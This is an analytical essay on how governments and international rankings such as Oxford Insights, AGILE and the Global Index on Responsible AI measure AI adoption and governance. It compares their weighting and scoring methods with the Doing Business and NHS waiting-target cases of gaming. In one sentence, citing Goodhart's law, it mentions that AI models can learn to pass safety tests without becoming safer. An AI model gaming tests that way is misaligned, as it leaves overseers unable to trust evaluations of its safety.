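Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, wrote to the chancellor in July 2026 that pursuing growth meant accepting that "not all harm can be prevented". The document, *Recommendations for the Financial Conduct Authority (section 1JA FSMA)* (2026), concerns economic growth in general rather than AI in particular. Rathi argued that the government should be clear about how it wanted to balance growth against its "overall risk appetite and associated risk metrics". The January letter to regulators contains no risk appetite or risk metrics.

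### What the government counted after a year

The government judged its own work in much the same way. DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), a progress report on the first year, came out the day after the letters. Its main result is that the government had met its commitments on 38 of the 50 actions. Each action counts once, so appointing sector champions for AI counts as much as expanding the institute that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

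The figures on skills mix courses with workers. Companies had delivered over one million AI courses towards a goal of training 10 million workers by 2030. One worker can take several courses, so the total does not show that the government is a tenth of the way to its goal. Completing a course also does not prove that a worker learned to use AI well.

DSIT reports that AI now assists with a third of chest X-rays in the National Health Service (NHS), or 2.4 million scans. It says this is "speeding up diagnoses and improving care" but gives no figures for either. In the 2025 plan, the purpose of the spending was faster diagnosis and treatment of lung cancer. A measure of success would therefore be how many cancers doctors found earlier, set against how many they missed and how many healthy people they alarmed. The number of AI-assisted scans would be 2.4 million whether AI helped doctors catch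 one more cancer in every 10,000 scans, benefiting 240 people, or led them to miss one more in every 10,000, harming 240.

In the progress report, DSIT comes closest to reporting a patient outcome when it says that the NHS is using AI to halve treatment time for stroke patients. Faster treatment is a good reason to expect better outcomes, because brain damage worsens while a patient waits, but hospitals would need to follow the patients to confirm it. DSIT does not report the number of patients, the treatment times before and after, or how many patients survived or recovered.

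The report also describes safety work in terms of activity. The AI Security Institute had more than 100 researchers and had tested 30 of the most advanced models. Kendall's foreword states an ambition to make Britain "the fastest adopting AI country in the G7", but there is no matching ambition to have the lowest rate of AI-related harm.

### How US agencies report their own use

The US rules cover how agencies use AI themselves, not how they regulate its use by others. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, set them out in April 2025 in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. OMB wants agencies to use more AI, and it told the larger ones to publish strategies for removing barriers to its use. Most agencies must also list their AI uses at least once a year, send the list to OMB and publish a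 version of it.

The number of entries on such a list measures adoption and has the same weakness as Norway's count of agencies, since a trivial use adds as much to the total as a consequential one.

Unlike the British ministers, OMB included specific safeguards in the same document. They apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system before using it and write an assessment of its likely effects. Once the system is running, the agency must monitor it for harm, train the staff who operate it, maintain human oversight and give people a way to appeal. OMB gave agencies a year to comply and told them to stop using any high-impact system that did not meet the requirements. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing, for instance if meeting it would increase overall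 risk or seriously impede critical work.

Suppose an agency uses AI to flag benefit claims as possible fraud. Under these rules, it should have tested the system, and a claimant who loses money because of a false flag should be able to appeal. The agency's monitoring might show how often these errors happen. But the safeguards are outputs, and OMB did not set a maximum error rate or require agencies to publish how many people their systems wrongly refused.

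## What do international AI rankings count?

Several organisations rank countries on AI, and some governments, such as Uzbekistan's, have made a higher ranking an official goal. The Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) sorts most of these rankings into two groups, one for AI development and adoption and the other for governance and responsibility. In both groups, most of a country's score comes from what it has, such as computing power, skilled people or laws, and very little comes from how AI benefits or harms people.

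### How many figures become one score

A composite index combines figures in different units, such as a number of data centres, a percentage of survey respondents, and a yes or no on whether a law exists. The publisher puts them on one scale, usually from 0 to 100. A common method gives the lowest country 0 and the highest 100, and places the rest in proportion. If adoption runs from 10 percent in the lowest country to 60 percent in the highest, a country at 30 percent scores (30 − 10) ÷ (60 − 10) × 100 = 40. If the highest country then rises to 90 percent and adoption elsewhere stays the same, the score of the country at 30 percent falls to 25.

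The publisher then decides how much each part should count. A country with 80 for infrastructure and 40 for governance scores 60 if the two count equally, 70 if infrastructure counts for three-quarters, and 50 if governance does. No statistical test can show which weighting is right, because the choice is a judgment about what matters.

Most publishers calculate the final score by adding up the weighted parts, so a gain in one part can offset a loss in another. For example, if a government expands AI use in its agencies and cuts back on supervising it, its adoption score might rise from 50 to 80 while its governance score falls from 70 to 42. The simple average would rise from 60 to 61, so the country would appear to have improved.

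The geometric mean, which for two scores is the square root of their product, gives the opposite result, falling from 59.2 to 58.0. It responds to proportional changes. The adoption score rose by 60 percent and the governance score fell by 40 percent, so their product fell by 4 percent (1.6 × 0.6 = 0.96).

A geometric mean makes it harder to offset weaker governance with higher adoption but doesn't rule it out. If governance had fallen only to 45, the geometric mean would have risen to 60. A geometric mean also makes the total zero if any single score is zero. Oxford Insights gives Bolivia 0 for policy capacity and 43.50 for governance, so the geometric mean would be zero despite the governance score. This gives publishers who cover poor countries some reason to prefer the simple average.

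### The Government AI Readiness Index

In earlier editions of its index, Oxford Insights assessed how ready a government was to use AI in public services. In the 2025 edition, Iida and colleagues instead assess to what extent a government can harness AI to benefit the public, which brings in hospitals, schools and the wider economy. One of their reasons is that good outcomes are not inevitable, and that a government also has to limit the harm AI does as people use it for more consequential purposes.

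The structure also changed. According to UCLA's *Data Critique*, the 2024 edition of the index had 40 indicators in three equally weighted pillars (its main headings). The 2025 edition has 69 indicators, grouped into 14 dimensions and six pillars. Between the two editions, China rose from 23rd to 8th and Spain from 31st to 13th. Because the question, indicators and weights all changed, the ranks alone can't show how much either country changed.

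Oxford Insights also had to correct its 2025 results, replacing the December 2025 version in January 2026 after finding incorrect scores. BusinessWorld's *Philippines improves seven spots in Government AI Readiness Index* placed the country 49th with 57.76 points. In the corrected table, the Philippines is 43rd, and its pillar scores give a total of about 60.5.

The January report does not list the 69 indicators or state the weights of the six pillars, but readers can calculate the weights from its published scores. They are 25 percent each for AI infrastructure and for development and diffusion, 15 percent each for governance and for public sector adoption, and 10 percent each for policy capacity and resilience. For the United States, the sum is 0.25 × 91.77 + 0.25 × 88.16 + 0.15 × 82.50 + 0.15 × 92.87 + 0.10 × 92.50 + 0.10 × 78.28 = 88.37, and the published total is 88.36. The same weights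 reproduce the published order of the top nine countries and, to within 0.01 of a point, the published totals for France, Britain, Canada, Brazil, Chile, Uruguay and Peru.

Without the list of indicators, a classification has to go by pillar. The table sorts the pillars by their published definitions.

| Pillar | Weight | What the definition covers | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI infrastructure | 25% | Computing capacity, technical infrastructure, data | Diffusion or capacity |
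| Development and diffusion | 25% | The AI industry, skilled people, use by firms, researchers and civil society | Diffusion or capacity |
| Public sector adoption | 15% | Testing AI in government, expanding what works, online services | Diffusion or capacity |
| Policy capacity | 10% | A national vision, resources for it, international cooperation | Diffusion or capacity |
| Governance | 15% | Principles, the government's own practices and structures, conditions for complying with rules | Safeguards, largely on paper |
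| Resilience | 10% | Managing social, economic and environmental effects, monitoring and preparing for security risks | Safeguards, on paper and in operation |

Diffusion and capacity therefore make up 75 percent of the score, and safeguards 25 percent. No pillar's definition includes a count of people harmed by AI.

The regional chapters suggest what the researchers looked for under the two safeguard pillars. In sub-Saharan Africa, Iida and colleagues found that the AI strategies of 13 countries included a commitment to monitor risks, but only four countries had a detailed method for assessing them. Only Namibia had published ethics guidelines, and only Kenya, which ranks 18th in the world for resilience, belonged to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. These are sensible things to check, but they are all documents or memberships.

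The governance scores also look coarse. Bahrain, Mauritius, Peru, Slovakia, Slovenia and the United Arab Emirates all score exactly 72.50, which would be unlikely for such different countries if the measurements were fine-grained. The pillar probably relies on a few judgments with few possible answers, such as whether a country has a given policy.

A country can score poorly on governance and still rank near the top. The United States ranks first overall, although 26 countries have higher governance scores. If its governance score were zero, its total would be about 76 and it would still rank eighth, just ahead of Australia. If its governance and resilience scores were both zero, it would rank 25th out of 195.

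The trade-off also shows up in the actual ranking. Portugal scores well above the United Arab Emirates for both governance (93.55 against 72.50) and resilience (69.68 against 43.15). Yet Portugal ranks 28th and the Emirates 19th, because the Emirates has much stronger infrastructure and uses more AI in its government.

Oxford Insights can defend these weights because it is assessing whether governments can harness AI, which they can't do if their countries lack the electricity, computers or skills to run it. Iida and colleagues also argue that governments work in different conditions and should be free to choose different approaches, such as formal law or voluntary standards. They say their measures capture whether people's rights and freedoms are preserved as the benefits arrive. The pillar definitions don't show how, and they include no measure of the benefits, such as patients treated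 sooner or pupils who learned more. In the theory behind the index, adoption is a step towards public benefit, and the score mostly measures such steps.

### Stanford, the IMF, the OECD and Microsoft

Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool, produced by the same institute as the AI Index, compares 36 countries on indicators such as research output, private investment and notable AI models. It measures how active a country's AI sector is, and the Portulans Institute groups it with indices of development and adoption. A government that cites its rank as evidence of good governance is using the tool for a different purpose.

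The AI Preparedness Index of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) covers four areas: digital infrastructure, skills and labour market policy, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. Only the last concerns safeguards. The IMF built the index to study which economies could absorb AI and gain from it, so the other three are the obvious things to count.

The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* describes the AI component of the organisation's Digital Government Index, which scores how well prepared central governments are to use AI "strategically and responsibly". Governments answer a survey, and the OECD scores their answers on national strategies, oversight and ethics bodies, openness about algorithms, and how much they use AI in operations, policymaking and services. A government can therefore raise its score by setting up an oversight body or by using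 AI in more places. The 2025 edition has no data for Germany or the United States because neither took part.

In February 2026 the OECD added a second index, the OECD.AI Index, which it describes as a way to measure national AI capabilities and track how far governments have implemented its own recommendation on AI (OECD, 2026). The index uses 28 indicators across five policy areas. Implementing a recommendation is an output, so even a full score would not show whether the recommendation had worked.

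Microsoft's AI diffusion reports, the simplest of the group, estimate the share of people in each country who use generative AI. In 2026, Japan's Cabinet Office cited them as evidence that the country was falling behind. Microsoft sells AI, so it stands to gain when a government treats a low share as a problem to fix. That is no reason to think the estimates are wrong, and few organisations have better data on use. But the estimates don't distinguish between people who use AI to check a diagnosis and people who use it to write fraudulent emails.

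Some of the gaps in these rankings come from a lack of data. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026 Chapter 3 Responsible AI* (2026) states that the standardised data needed to track fairness, privacy and explainability over time does not exist. Publishers therefore have no standardised data for ranking countries on how fairly their AI systems treat people.

### The AGILE Index

Two other indices are meant to measure governance itself. The World Economic Forum's *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI* (2025) describes one, the AGILE Index, as a snapshot of how legal frameworks, institutional capacity and societal safeguards are evolving. In *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2025) score 40 countries on 43 indicators. They work at institutions in Beijing, receive funding from the Chinese state and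 the city government, and rank China first. They also publish their indicators, sources and formulas, so readers can check how the scores are calculated.

The index's four pillars are AI development level, governance environment, governance instruments and governance effectiveness, and each supplies a quarter of the total. The pillars are divided into 17 dimensions. Dimensions within each pillar are weighted equally, as are the indicators within each dimension. This structure lets readers classify every indicator and calculate its weight.

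| Type of indicator | Number | Share of the total score | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion or capacity | 32 | 65% | AI patents, data centres, private investment, internet use by older people, public trust in AI |
| Safeguard on paper | 10 | 22% | A general AI law, official principles, a governance body, an impact assessment scheme |
| Safeguard in operation | 0 | 0% | None |
| Measured harm | 1 | 12.5% | Recorded AI incidents |

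Some of these placements are debatable. Three indicators on national AI strategies are in the first row because a strategy may do nothing except promote AI. Moving them down would make the first two counts 29 and 13. Several others measure public opinion, which is not strictly use or capacity. The zero is harder to dispute, because Zeng and colleagues check whether a country has a law, a body or a certification scheme, but not whether anyone has enforced the law or withdrawn a faulty system.

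The "governance effectiveness" pillar has 17 indicators, none of which measures whether governance works. They include the ratio of men to women among AI researchers, the number of widely used open AI models a country has released, and the share of its AI papers that deal with governance. Zeng and colleagues also include companies' willingness to adopt AI, taken from a 2022 IBM survey on firms that had deployed AI or were exploring it, so a country scores higher on governance effectiveness when more of its firms use AI.

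Public trust is a similarly flawed measure. A country scores higher if more of its people believe that companies using AI will protect their data, whether or not the companies do. Zeng and colleagues find that awareness, trust and optimism about AI tend to be lower in richer countries. People there may be governed worse, or they may know more about what can go wrong, and a survey of attitudes doesn't show which. The main source for these indicators is an Ipsos poll of 32 countries, so at least eight of the 40 are missing from it. Where a score is missing, the researchers generally estimate it from the country's other scores.

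Laws receive 0, 50 or 100 points. A country with a general AI law in force gets 100, and one with only a draft gets 50. South Korea got 50 because its law had passed but hadn't yet taken effect. European Union members get 100 for applying the AI Act. The law's content doesn't affect the score. A national strategy is also worth 100, and since all 40 countries have one, they all score the same on that indicator. A strategy with verifiable targets or specific plans earns another 100, and a target to double AI use would qualify just as a target to halve accidents would.

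Zeng and colleagues attribute the United States' fall from first to second place mainly to a looser approach to AI legislation, including the repeal of an executive order on AI safety. Their index counts an executive order as law. Going from a law in force to a draft lowers the score on one indicator by 50 points. That indicator is one of three in its dimension, the dimension is one of seven in its pillar, and the pillar is one of four, so the total falls by 50 ÷ 84, or about 0.6 of a point, before some further rescaling. This small difference can decide the order of two countries with close scores. The change was in the government's written policy, and the index has no indicator of whether Americans became less safe as a result.

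The index is designed on the principle that "the level of governance should match the level of development". This is sensible, because a country with little AI needs fewer rules for it. But adding the development score to the total doesn't test whether the two match. A country with a huge AI industry and weak rules could outscore one with a modest industry and rules to suit. Zeng and colleagues also compare the two pillars separately, which tests the principle better than the rank does. They class Ireland, Israel and New Zealand as "governance shortfallers", whose AI sectors have outgrown their rules.

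### What happens when an index counts incidents

AGILE is the only index discussed here known to include a count of harmful events, and it gives that count more weight than any other indicator. Zeng and colleagues collect incidents from four public databases and score each country on both its total and the ratio of that total to GDP. They subtract this incident score from 100, so countries with more recorded incidents score lower. The result makes up half of the governance environment pillar, or one-eighth of the whole score.

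To rescale its figures, the index compares each country with the average:

score = 25 × (country's figure − average) ÷ standard deviation + 50

The standard deviation measures how widely the countries differ. A country exactly at the average scores 50, and one two standard deviations above it scores 100, the maximum. Where a few countries far exceed the rest, the scoring uses a more elaborate version of this method.

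This method penalizes countries that keep good records. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 incidents in a year. In the first, journalists and regulators look for incidents, and 600 reach the databases. In the second, 100 do. If the average is 300 and the standard deviation is 200, the first country's incident score is 25 × (600 − 300) ÷ 200 + 50 = 87.5, and the second's is 25. The index subtracts these scores from 100, which gives 12.5 and 75. This result makes up one-eighth of the total, so the first country's total ends up 7.8 points lower than it would with the second's records, although its people are no worse off. Countries in the index's middle tier score between 50 and 60, so 7.8 points could move a country into another tier.

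A government that required companies to report AI accidents could therefore lose points if the reports reached the databases. Dividing by GDP adjusts for the size of an economy, but not for how much AI its people use or how thoroughly anyone looks for incidents.

This may already affect the results. High-income countries mostly do better on the other half of the environment pillar, which covers general quality of government, digital development and sustainable development. Yet they average 71 on the whole pillar, while middle-income countries average 72. Zeng and colleagues explain that the middle-income group benefits from "lower AI risk exposure". Those countries may have fewer incidents because they use less AI, but they may also have fewer journalists and regulators to record incidents.

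Because the index compares each country with the average, it can show that one country records more incidents than another, but not that the world as a whole has become more dangerous. According to Zeng and colleagues, recorded incidents worldwide rose by 104 percent in 2024. If every country's figure had exactly doubled, the average and the standard deviation would have doubled too, and no country's score would have changed.

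The researchers call the incident count "risk exposure" and treat it as one of the conditions a government faces, not as a result of policy. In their view, more incidents make governance more urgent. That is a reasonable use of the data. But such conditions don't belong in a total that ranks how well governments perform, because a government then loses points for facing a harder task.

### The Global Index on Responsible AI

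The second edition of this index, from July 2026, pays more attention to whether safeguards operate. In the first edition, the publisher concluded that AI governance was "more theoretical than practical" (Global Center on AI Governance, 2024). The researchers now record separately whether a country has a policy framework on a subject and whether anyone has put it into practice. African Wireless Communications' *AI is advancing faster than governments can protect people* (2026) reports that the researchers hired one local expert in each of 135 countries and collected more than 68,000 data points.

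They found evidence of implementation for 55 percent of active frameworks, and for 45 percent in the Global South. An index that counted only frameworks, as AGILE mostly does, would give full credit to those without such evidence. Implementation here includes budgets and consultations as well as oversight mechanisms and monitoring systems. A ministry that has budgeted for inspections of AI systems has gone further than one that has only announced them, but it may not have inspected anything yet.

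The first edition dealt with the gap between law and practice differently. *The Global Index on Responsible AI* (2024), by LIRNEasia, a think tank that supervised some of the index's researchers in Asia, explains that the index adjusted its policy data for general conditions such as freedom of expression and association. These conditions matter because people who can complain freely are more likely to expose a faulty system. But the adjustment is only a rough substitute for checking whether an AI law is enforced, since a country with a free press can still leave its AI law unenforced.

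The index does not consist entirely of safeguards. Adeleke and colleagues, who produced the second edition, also give credit for AI literacy, retraining and technology in local languages, all of which help AI to spread. Governments seem to find these easier to act on than protections:

| Subject of the framework | Countries that have one, out of 135 |
|---|---|
| Retraining and new skills for workers | 72 |
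| AI literacy | 71 |
| Children's rights | 55 |
| Misinformation and violence that AI makes easier | 49 |
| Protection of workers | 39 |

African governments have put 65.5 percent of their frameworks on labour and skills into practice, but only 20.5 percent of those on ethics and sustainability. A country with a good retraining programme and no protection for workers still scores on labour and skills. This imbalance is visible in the separate indicators but not in the total score.

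The index measures results only through its deduction for unacceptable uses of AI, which takes 2 to 5 points from a country with 50. The deduction depends on public evidence, and the researchers found that only 18 percent of countries require the government to disclose the AI systems it uses. A government that discloses nothing is therefore more likely to keep its points. AGILE's incident count has the same weakness, but the effect is milder here because the deduction is smaller.

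### Two measures of governance that disagree

Indices that measure the quality of governance well should rank countries in roughly the same order. The table compares the governance pillar of the Oxford Insights index with the total score in the Global Index on Responsible AI. The two use different scales, so only the rankings can be compared.

| Country | Oxford Insights, overall rank | Oxford Insights, governance score | Global Index on Responsible AI, total score |
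|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 17 | 94.57 | 71.39 |
| China | 8 | 91.14 | 43.58 |
| South Korea | 5 | 90.73 | 47.69 |
| United States | 1 | 82.50 | 53.34 |
| Chile | 50 | 53.54 | 61.91 |
| Kyrgyzstan | 119 | 30.98 | 51.64 |

I chose these six because they show where the indices part ways, so the table exaggerates how often they do.

Britain, France, Norway and the Netherlands do well on both measures, but China is almost nine points ahead of the United States on one and almost ten behind on the other. Kyrgyzstan has the lowest governance score of the six in the Oxford Insights index but ranks second in Asia in the Global Index on Responsible AI, ahead of South Korea, Singapore and China.

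The indices count different things, which explains part of this. The Global Index on Responsible AI also scores the rule of law and the work of civil society, which probably accounts for much of China's lower score. Kyrgyzstan's result is harder to explain this way.

Ireland has the highest governance score of all 195 countries in the Oxford Insights index and ranks third in the Global Index on Responsible AI, but Zeng and colleagues call it a governance shortfaller because they compare its rules with the size of its AI sector. Each judgment follows from the publisher's own definition. To find out which definition best identifies countries where people are safer, researchers would have to compare the scores with a record of harm that is equally complete in every country, and no such record exists.

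## Do governments change policy to raise a score?

Some governments do. Uzbekistan's president has made a top-50 place in the Oxford Insights index a national target, and his officials worked with the index's publisher while the country rose in the ranking. It is harder to establish whether the target caused the rise or benefited Uzbeks. The best evidence on how governments respond to scores comes from two cases outside AI, a World Bank ranking of business rules and waiting-time targets in English hospitals.

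People who know what an assessor counts start working towards that instead of the goal behind it, so the count becomes less informative. This is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made the observation in 1975 when writing about monetary policy. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, applies it to AI models, which can learn to pass safety tests without becoming safer. The psychologist Donald Campbell made a related point about public statistics in the same decade. Campbell's law holds that the more a government relies on an indicator to make decisions, the more people will corrupt it, and the more it will distort the work it is supposed to monitor.

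Suppose an index awards points to any country with an AI inspectorate. One government hires forty inspectors, who find faulty systems and stop them. A second opens an office but gives it no staff, because the index doesn't count staff. A third reports an office that does not exist. The score rises equally in all three countries, but only the first has really improved, while the second neglected what isn't scored and the third manipulated its data. Bevan and Hood, two British scholars of public administration, argue in *Have Targets Improved Performance in the English NHS?* (2006) that when reported performance meets a target, neither the government nor the public can tell whether all is well.

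### Uzbekistan's top-50 target

One of the four headline targets in Uzbekistan's national AI strategy is a place among the top 50 countries in the Government AI Readiness Index. The strategy starts from 87th place and aims for 75th in 2026, 65th in 2028 and 50th in 2030. President Shavkat Mirziyoyev approved it in October 2024 with the resolution *On the approval of the Strategy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), and made the minister of digital technologies personally accountable for carrying out the resolution. Under an action plan item on improving the country's position in AI rankings, officials were also to bring in international experts by May 2025 and send proposals to the cabinet by September.

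The strategy has eleven numerical indicators, including the number of AI projects, laboratories and trained specialists, and the value of AI software. None counts errors, complaints or people harmed. The action plan calls for ethical rules and a regulation to protect personal data in AI systems, but it measures progress on both by the date officials submit a draft.

Uzbekistan passed the first two of these milestones years early. It ranked 87th in 2023, 70th in 2024 and 62nd in 2025, according to Gov.uz's *Uzbekistan has risen 25 places in two years* (2025). *The implementation of artificial intelligence technologies to be elevated* (2025) reports that Mirziyoyev credited the 17-place rise in 2024 to the strategy and a new AI centre. But the strategy was only a few weeks old when that year ended. The Tashkent Times reported that the 2024 edition of the index highlighted Uzbekistan as one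 of several poorer countries that had formalised their AI plans that year. Publishing the strategy may therefore have helped raise the rank before the strategy had changed much else.

The eight places gained in 2025 are even weaker evidence, because Oxford Insights changed its question, indicators and weights for that edition. Two governments that advertised their 2025 results had risen further. Kazakhstan rose 16 places to 60th, according to The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Leads Central Asia in Government AI Readiness, Ranks 60th Globally*, and Ukraine rose 14 places to 40th, according to its Ministry of Digital Transformation's *+14 spots in a year* (2025).

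Turkey's AI strategy for 2021 to 2025 also set a goal of ranking among the top 20 countries in international AI indices, and Vietnam's 2021 strategy aims for the world's top 50 by 2030.

Uzbekistan scores high on the pillars where a government can earn points by writing policy. The table uses the 2025 pillar scores from UzDaily's *Uzbekistan Improves Its Ranking in Global Government AI Readiness Index* and the weights calculated earlier from the index's published results.

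| Pillar | Weight | Uzbekistan's score | Points added to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy capacity | 10% | 80.50 | 8.05 |
| Governance | 15% | 79.13 | 11.87 |
| Public sector adoption | 15% | 64.42 | 9.66 |
| AI infrastructure | 25% | 45.87 | 11.47 |
| Resilience | 10% | 39.61 | 3.96 |
| Development and diffusion | 25% | 38.72 | 9.68 |
| Total | 100% | | 54.69 |

Ismailov (2026), in *Uzbekistan improves position in Government AI Readiness Index 2025*, gives policy capacity as 88.50, but only 80.50 produces the published total.

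Uzbekistan scores less than four points below the United States on governance and well above the United Arab Emirates. Its resilience score, which covers monitoring and preparing for risks, is about half its governance score. Perfect scores for policy capacity and governance would add 5.1 points to its total. That would take Uzbekistan most of the way to 50th place if other countries' scores did not change, since the Philippines ranks 43rd with about 60.5. A government that wanted to raise its rank quickly would therefore have good reason to write policies first. But a government that ignored rankings could have the same scores, because a lower-middle-income state can afford a strategy long before it can afford data centres.

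### What changed in practice

The changes include new computing hardware. According to *Priority tasks defined for the development of the artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2026), officials told Mirziyoyev in August 2026 that a new supercomputer had reached 90 percent utilisation within a month and that more than 1.5 million people had earned AI certificates. The same briefing repeated the goal of a top-50 place by 2030. Mirziyoyev had already ordered ministries to speed up AI adoption in 2021, so he might well have bought the computers even without a ranking goal.

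There is less evidence that safeguards operate. Gov.uz's *Uzbekistan Advances 25 Positions in Global AI Readiness Ranking* (2026) links the rise to cooperation with Oxford Insights that began in 2024. Most of the results it lists are documents on subjects such as ethics, public procurement and public-sector AI use. Rakhmonova's report for the state news agency, *AI capacity has increased*, describes the next stage as "practical implementation". The government has produced at least some guidance for the people who need it, including an *AI use guide for civil servants* with advice on whether a project needs AI at all.

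Mirziyoyev's resolution also gives the new AI centre conflicting jobs. The centre must evaluate AI systems, and it shares responsibility for raising the country's rank. It is also expected to fund itself, and its permitted income includes service fees and the sale of stakes in start-ups. The centre therefore has reasons to approve systems and few reasons to publicise their faults.

UNDP's *Advancing AI in the Private Sector in Uzbekistan* (2026) lists poor digital literacy in rural areas, unsettled regulation and limited involvement by private firms as problems Uzbekistan still faces. Kun.uz's *Uzbekistan ranks lowest in Central Asia in Global AI Readiness Index* (November 2024) covers a different ranking from the Oxford Insights index, whose 2024 edition put Uzbekistan first in the region. A government that targets one index can improve on it without improving on others meant to measure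 much the same thing.

Oxford Insights is a consulting firm that also publishes the index. Its staff presumably know which policies earn points, and a client's rise in the index reflects well on the firm. The firm and Uzbekistan have also discussed opening an Oxford Insights office there. There is no evidence that anyone altered Uzbekistan's scores, and the firm's advice may have been good. The World Bank was in a similar position with its Doing Business ranking, and researchers have studied that case far more closely.

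### The race to climb Doing Business

Doing Business was an annual World Bank report that scored countries on how quickly and cheaply a firm could deal with regulation, for example by registering a company or getting a building permit. The Bank published the report's first data in 2002 and its first full ranking in 2006. Several leaders made it national policy to improve their country's rank. Vladimir Putin ordered that Russia rise from 120th in 2011 to 20th in 2018, and Indonesia aimed for 40th.

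Doshi, Kelley and Simmons (2019), in *The Power of Ranking*, tested whether the World Bank's Ease of Doing Business ranking changed what governments did. They first compared the more than 50 countries, including Uzbekistan, that had a committee using the Bank's indicators to plan reforms with countries that had none. Between 2007 and 2014, countries with committees made an average of 2.7 reforms a year, against 1.2 elsewhere. Countries with committees rose 11 places on average, while the others fell 13. Each reform also raised their rank by more, about 1.03 places against 0.55, which suggests that the committees chose reforms with the score in mind.

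This comparison can't show that the committees caused the extra reforms, because governments keen on reform may have been more likely to set up a committee. The two groups were similar in economic growth, type of government and initial rank, which makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. The researchers also didn't know when each committee began, so they could not compare the same country before and after.

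Doshi and colleagues next looked for a change in 2006, when the full ranking appeared, in four measures of starting a business in 134 countries: the number of procedures, the days required, the cost and the minimum capital. All four were already improving before 2006 and improved more afterwards. Once the model allowed for a steady trend, only cost and procedures still showed a change in 2006. The immediate drops were about 5 percent for cost and 2 percent for procedures, and neither result was statistically strong. The researchers call the effects modest and point out that the Bank had introduced its ratings gradually, which would make any sudden effect of the ranking harder to detect.

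Governments said they wanted a better Doing Business rank to attract investors, so the researchers tested the effect of rank on 150 American investment professionals. Everyone read the same four economic facts about an unnamed country. One group also learned that it ranked 30th, another that it ranked 130th, and a control group saw no rank. On a seven-point scale, those who saw 30th were 1.1 points more willing to recommend investing than those who saw 130th. They were barely more willing than the control group, so most of the difference came from the low rank putting people off. The experiment measured stated intentions about an imaginary country, and real investors have much more information.

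India shows how far a government might go to raise its score. Narendra Modi promised to take the country from about 130th to 50th, and later to 30th. His officials drew up 46 proposals that closely followed the Bank's indicators, and began ranking India's states on a 98-point plan. India later rose 30 places in a single edition. Uzbekistan similarly plans to rate its ministries and regions on how far they have put AI to use.

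The World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group judged whether the reforms were good, which Doshi and colleagues did not try to do. In *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*, it found that some were good and others changed little. Morocco's reform committee went on to address problems that the ranking did not cover, and India and Russia extended their reforms beyond the cities it measured. Another country's government thoroughly streamlined building permits, but businesses reported that they still had to meet an official who expected a bribe. The evaluators also read ten of the memos in which Bank staff advised governments on reform. The memos contained useful advice on raising scores but rarely drew on other sources, so they risked missing each country's main problems.

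### How Doing Business ended

The manipulation that ended Doing Business took place inside the World Bank. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), a report by a law firm the Bank had hired, is based on some 80,000 documents and interviews with more than three dozen current and former employees.

In October 2017, the draft ranking put China 85th, down from 78th the year before. The Bank was then negotiating with its member countries for more capital, and Chinese officials had complained repeatedly about China's rank. Aides to the Bank's president asked staff to test the effect of adding Hong Kong's data to China's. Staff eventually changed three of China's data points instead, choosing ones they could find some justification for changing. The changes raised China's score by nearly one point and returned it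 to 78th.

Machen and colleagues concluded that Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, had played a key role in the pressure to change the data. She responded, "I disagree fundamentally with the findings", according to Fox Business' *World Bank cancels flagship 'doing business' report after investigation*. The investigators did not accuse Chinese officials of misconduct.

They also found that, in the 2020 edition, staff raised Saudi Arabia's score so that the country would overtake Jordan as the most improved, and withheld credit for three reforms in Azerbaijan. Saudi Arabia was paying the Bank for advice on matters that the report scored, and most of the employees interviewed raised this kind of conflict of interest. Client governments told the Independent Evaluation Group that they saw no such problem, but they also hoped for better scores. After corrections and an internal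 audit, the World Bank (2021) discontinued the report.

### Waiting times in English hospitals

English hospitals offer evidence on what happens when a score threatens people's jobs. In the early 2000s, the British government set waiting-time targets, published star ratings for hospitals and ambulance services, and made it clear that managers of the worst performers could be dismissed. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes this as combining targets with "an element of terror", and compares the reported gains with what auditors and inspectors had found.

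Performance on the targets did improve. Waiting times in England fell "sharply and steadily", according to the writer Nicholas Timmins, quoted in an LSE profile of Bevan's work. Comparing England with the United Kingdom's other health services gives this more weight than a simple before-and-after comparison would. The Research Excellence Framework's *Using targets and incentives to improve the quality of public services* explains that the four services were very similar except in how governments ran them.

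One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target, and 25 patients lost vision over two years. Ambulance services had to reach most life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Some services recorded suspiciously many arrivals just under that limit, and inspectors found that staff had altered response times.

Bevan and Hood did not measure how common each response was, so their work can't show whether the shorter waits outweighed the damage. It does show why a government should check what its targets leave out. They divide health care performance into a small part with good measures, such as waiting times, a larger part with imperfect measures, such as death rates, and a still larger part with no usable data, which includes much of the quality of care. Managers under pressure to hit a waiting-time target can let what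 isn't measured get worse without anyone noticing.

### How far the lessons apply to AI

AI indices probably exert less pressure than either of these systems did. Doing Business had almost 5 million website visitors a year by 2017, and by one count, online media mentioned it more often from 2010 to 2017 than seven rival indices combined. A United States aid programme used some of its indicators to decide which countries to fund. No comparable funding is known to depend on a country's place in an AI index, and a minister whose country slips a few places is unlikely to face the consequences that English hospital managers did. Weaker incentives should mean less outright manipulation, but AI indices may also receive less scrutiny. Even though many people read Doing Business, the Bank took nearly three years to uncover the changes to China's data.

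AI scores are also harder for governments to change than Doing Business scores were. Much of Doing Business rested on rules that a parliament could rewrite quickly, whereas half of the Oxford Insights score depends on infrastructure and on AI development and diffusion, which take years and money to build. A government seeking a higher rank is most likely to start with the parts that depend on policy documents, because they are the easiest to raise. Whether it then puts those documents into practice depends on whether anyone checks.

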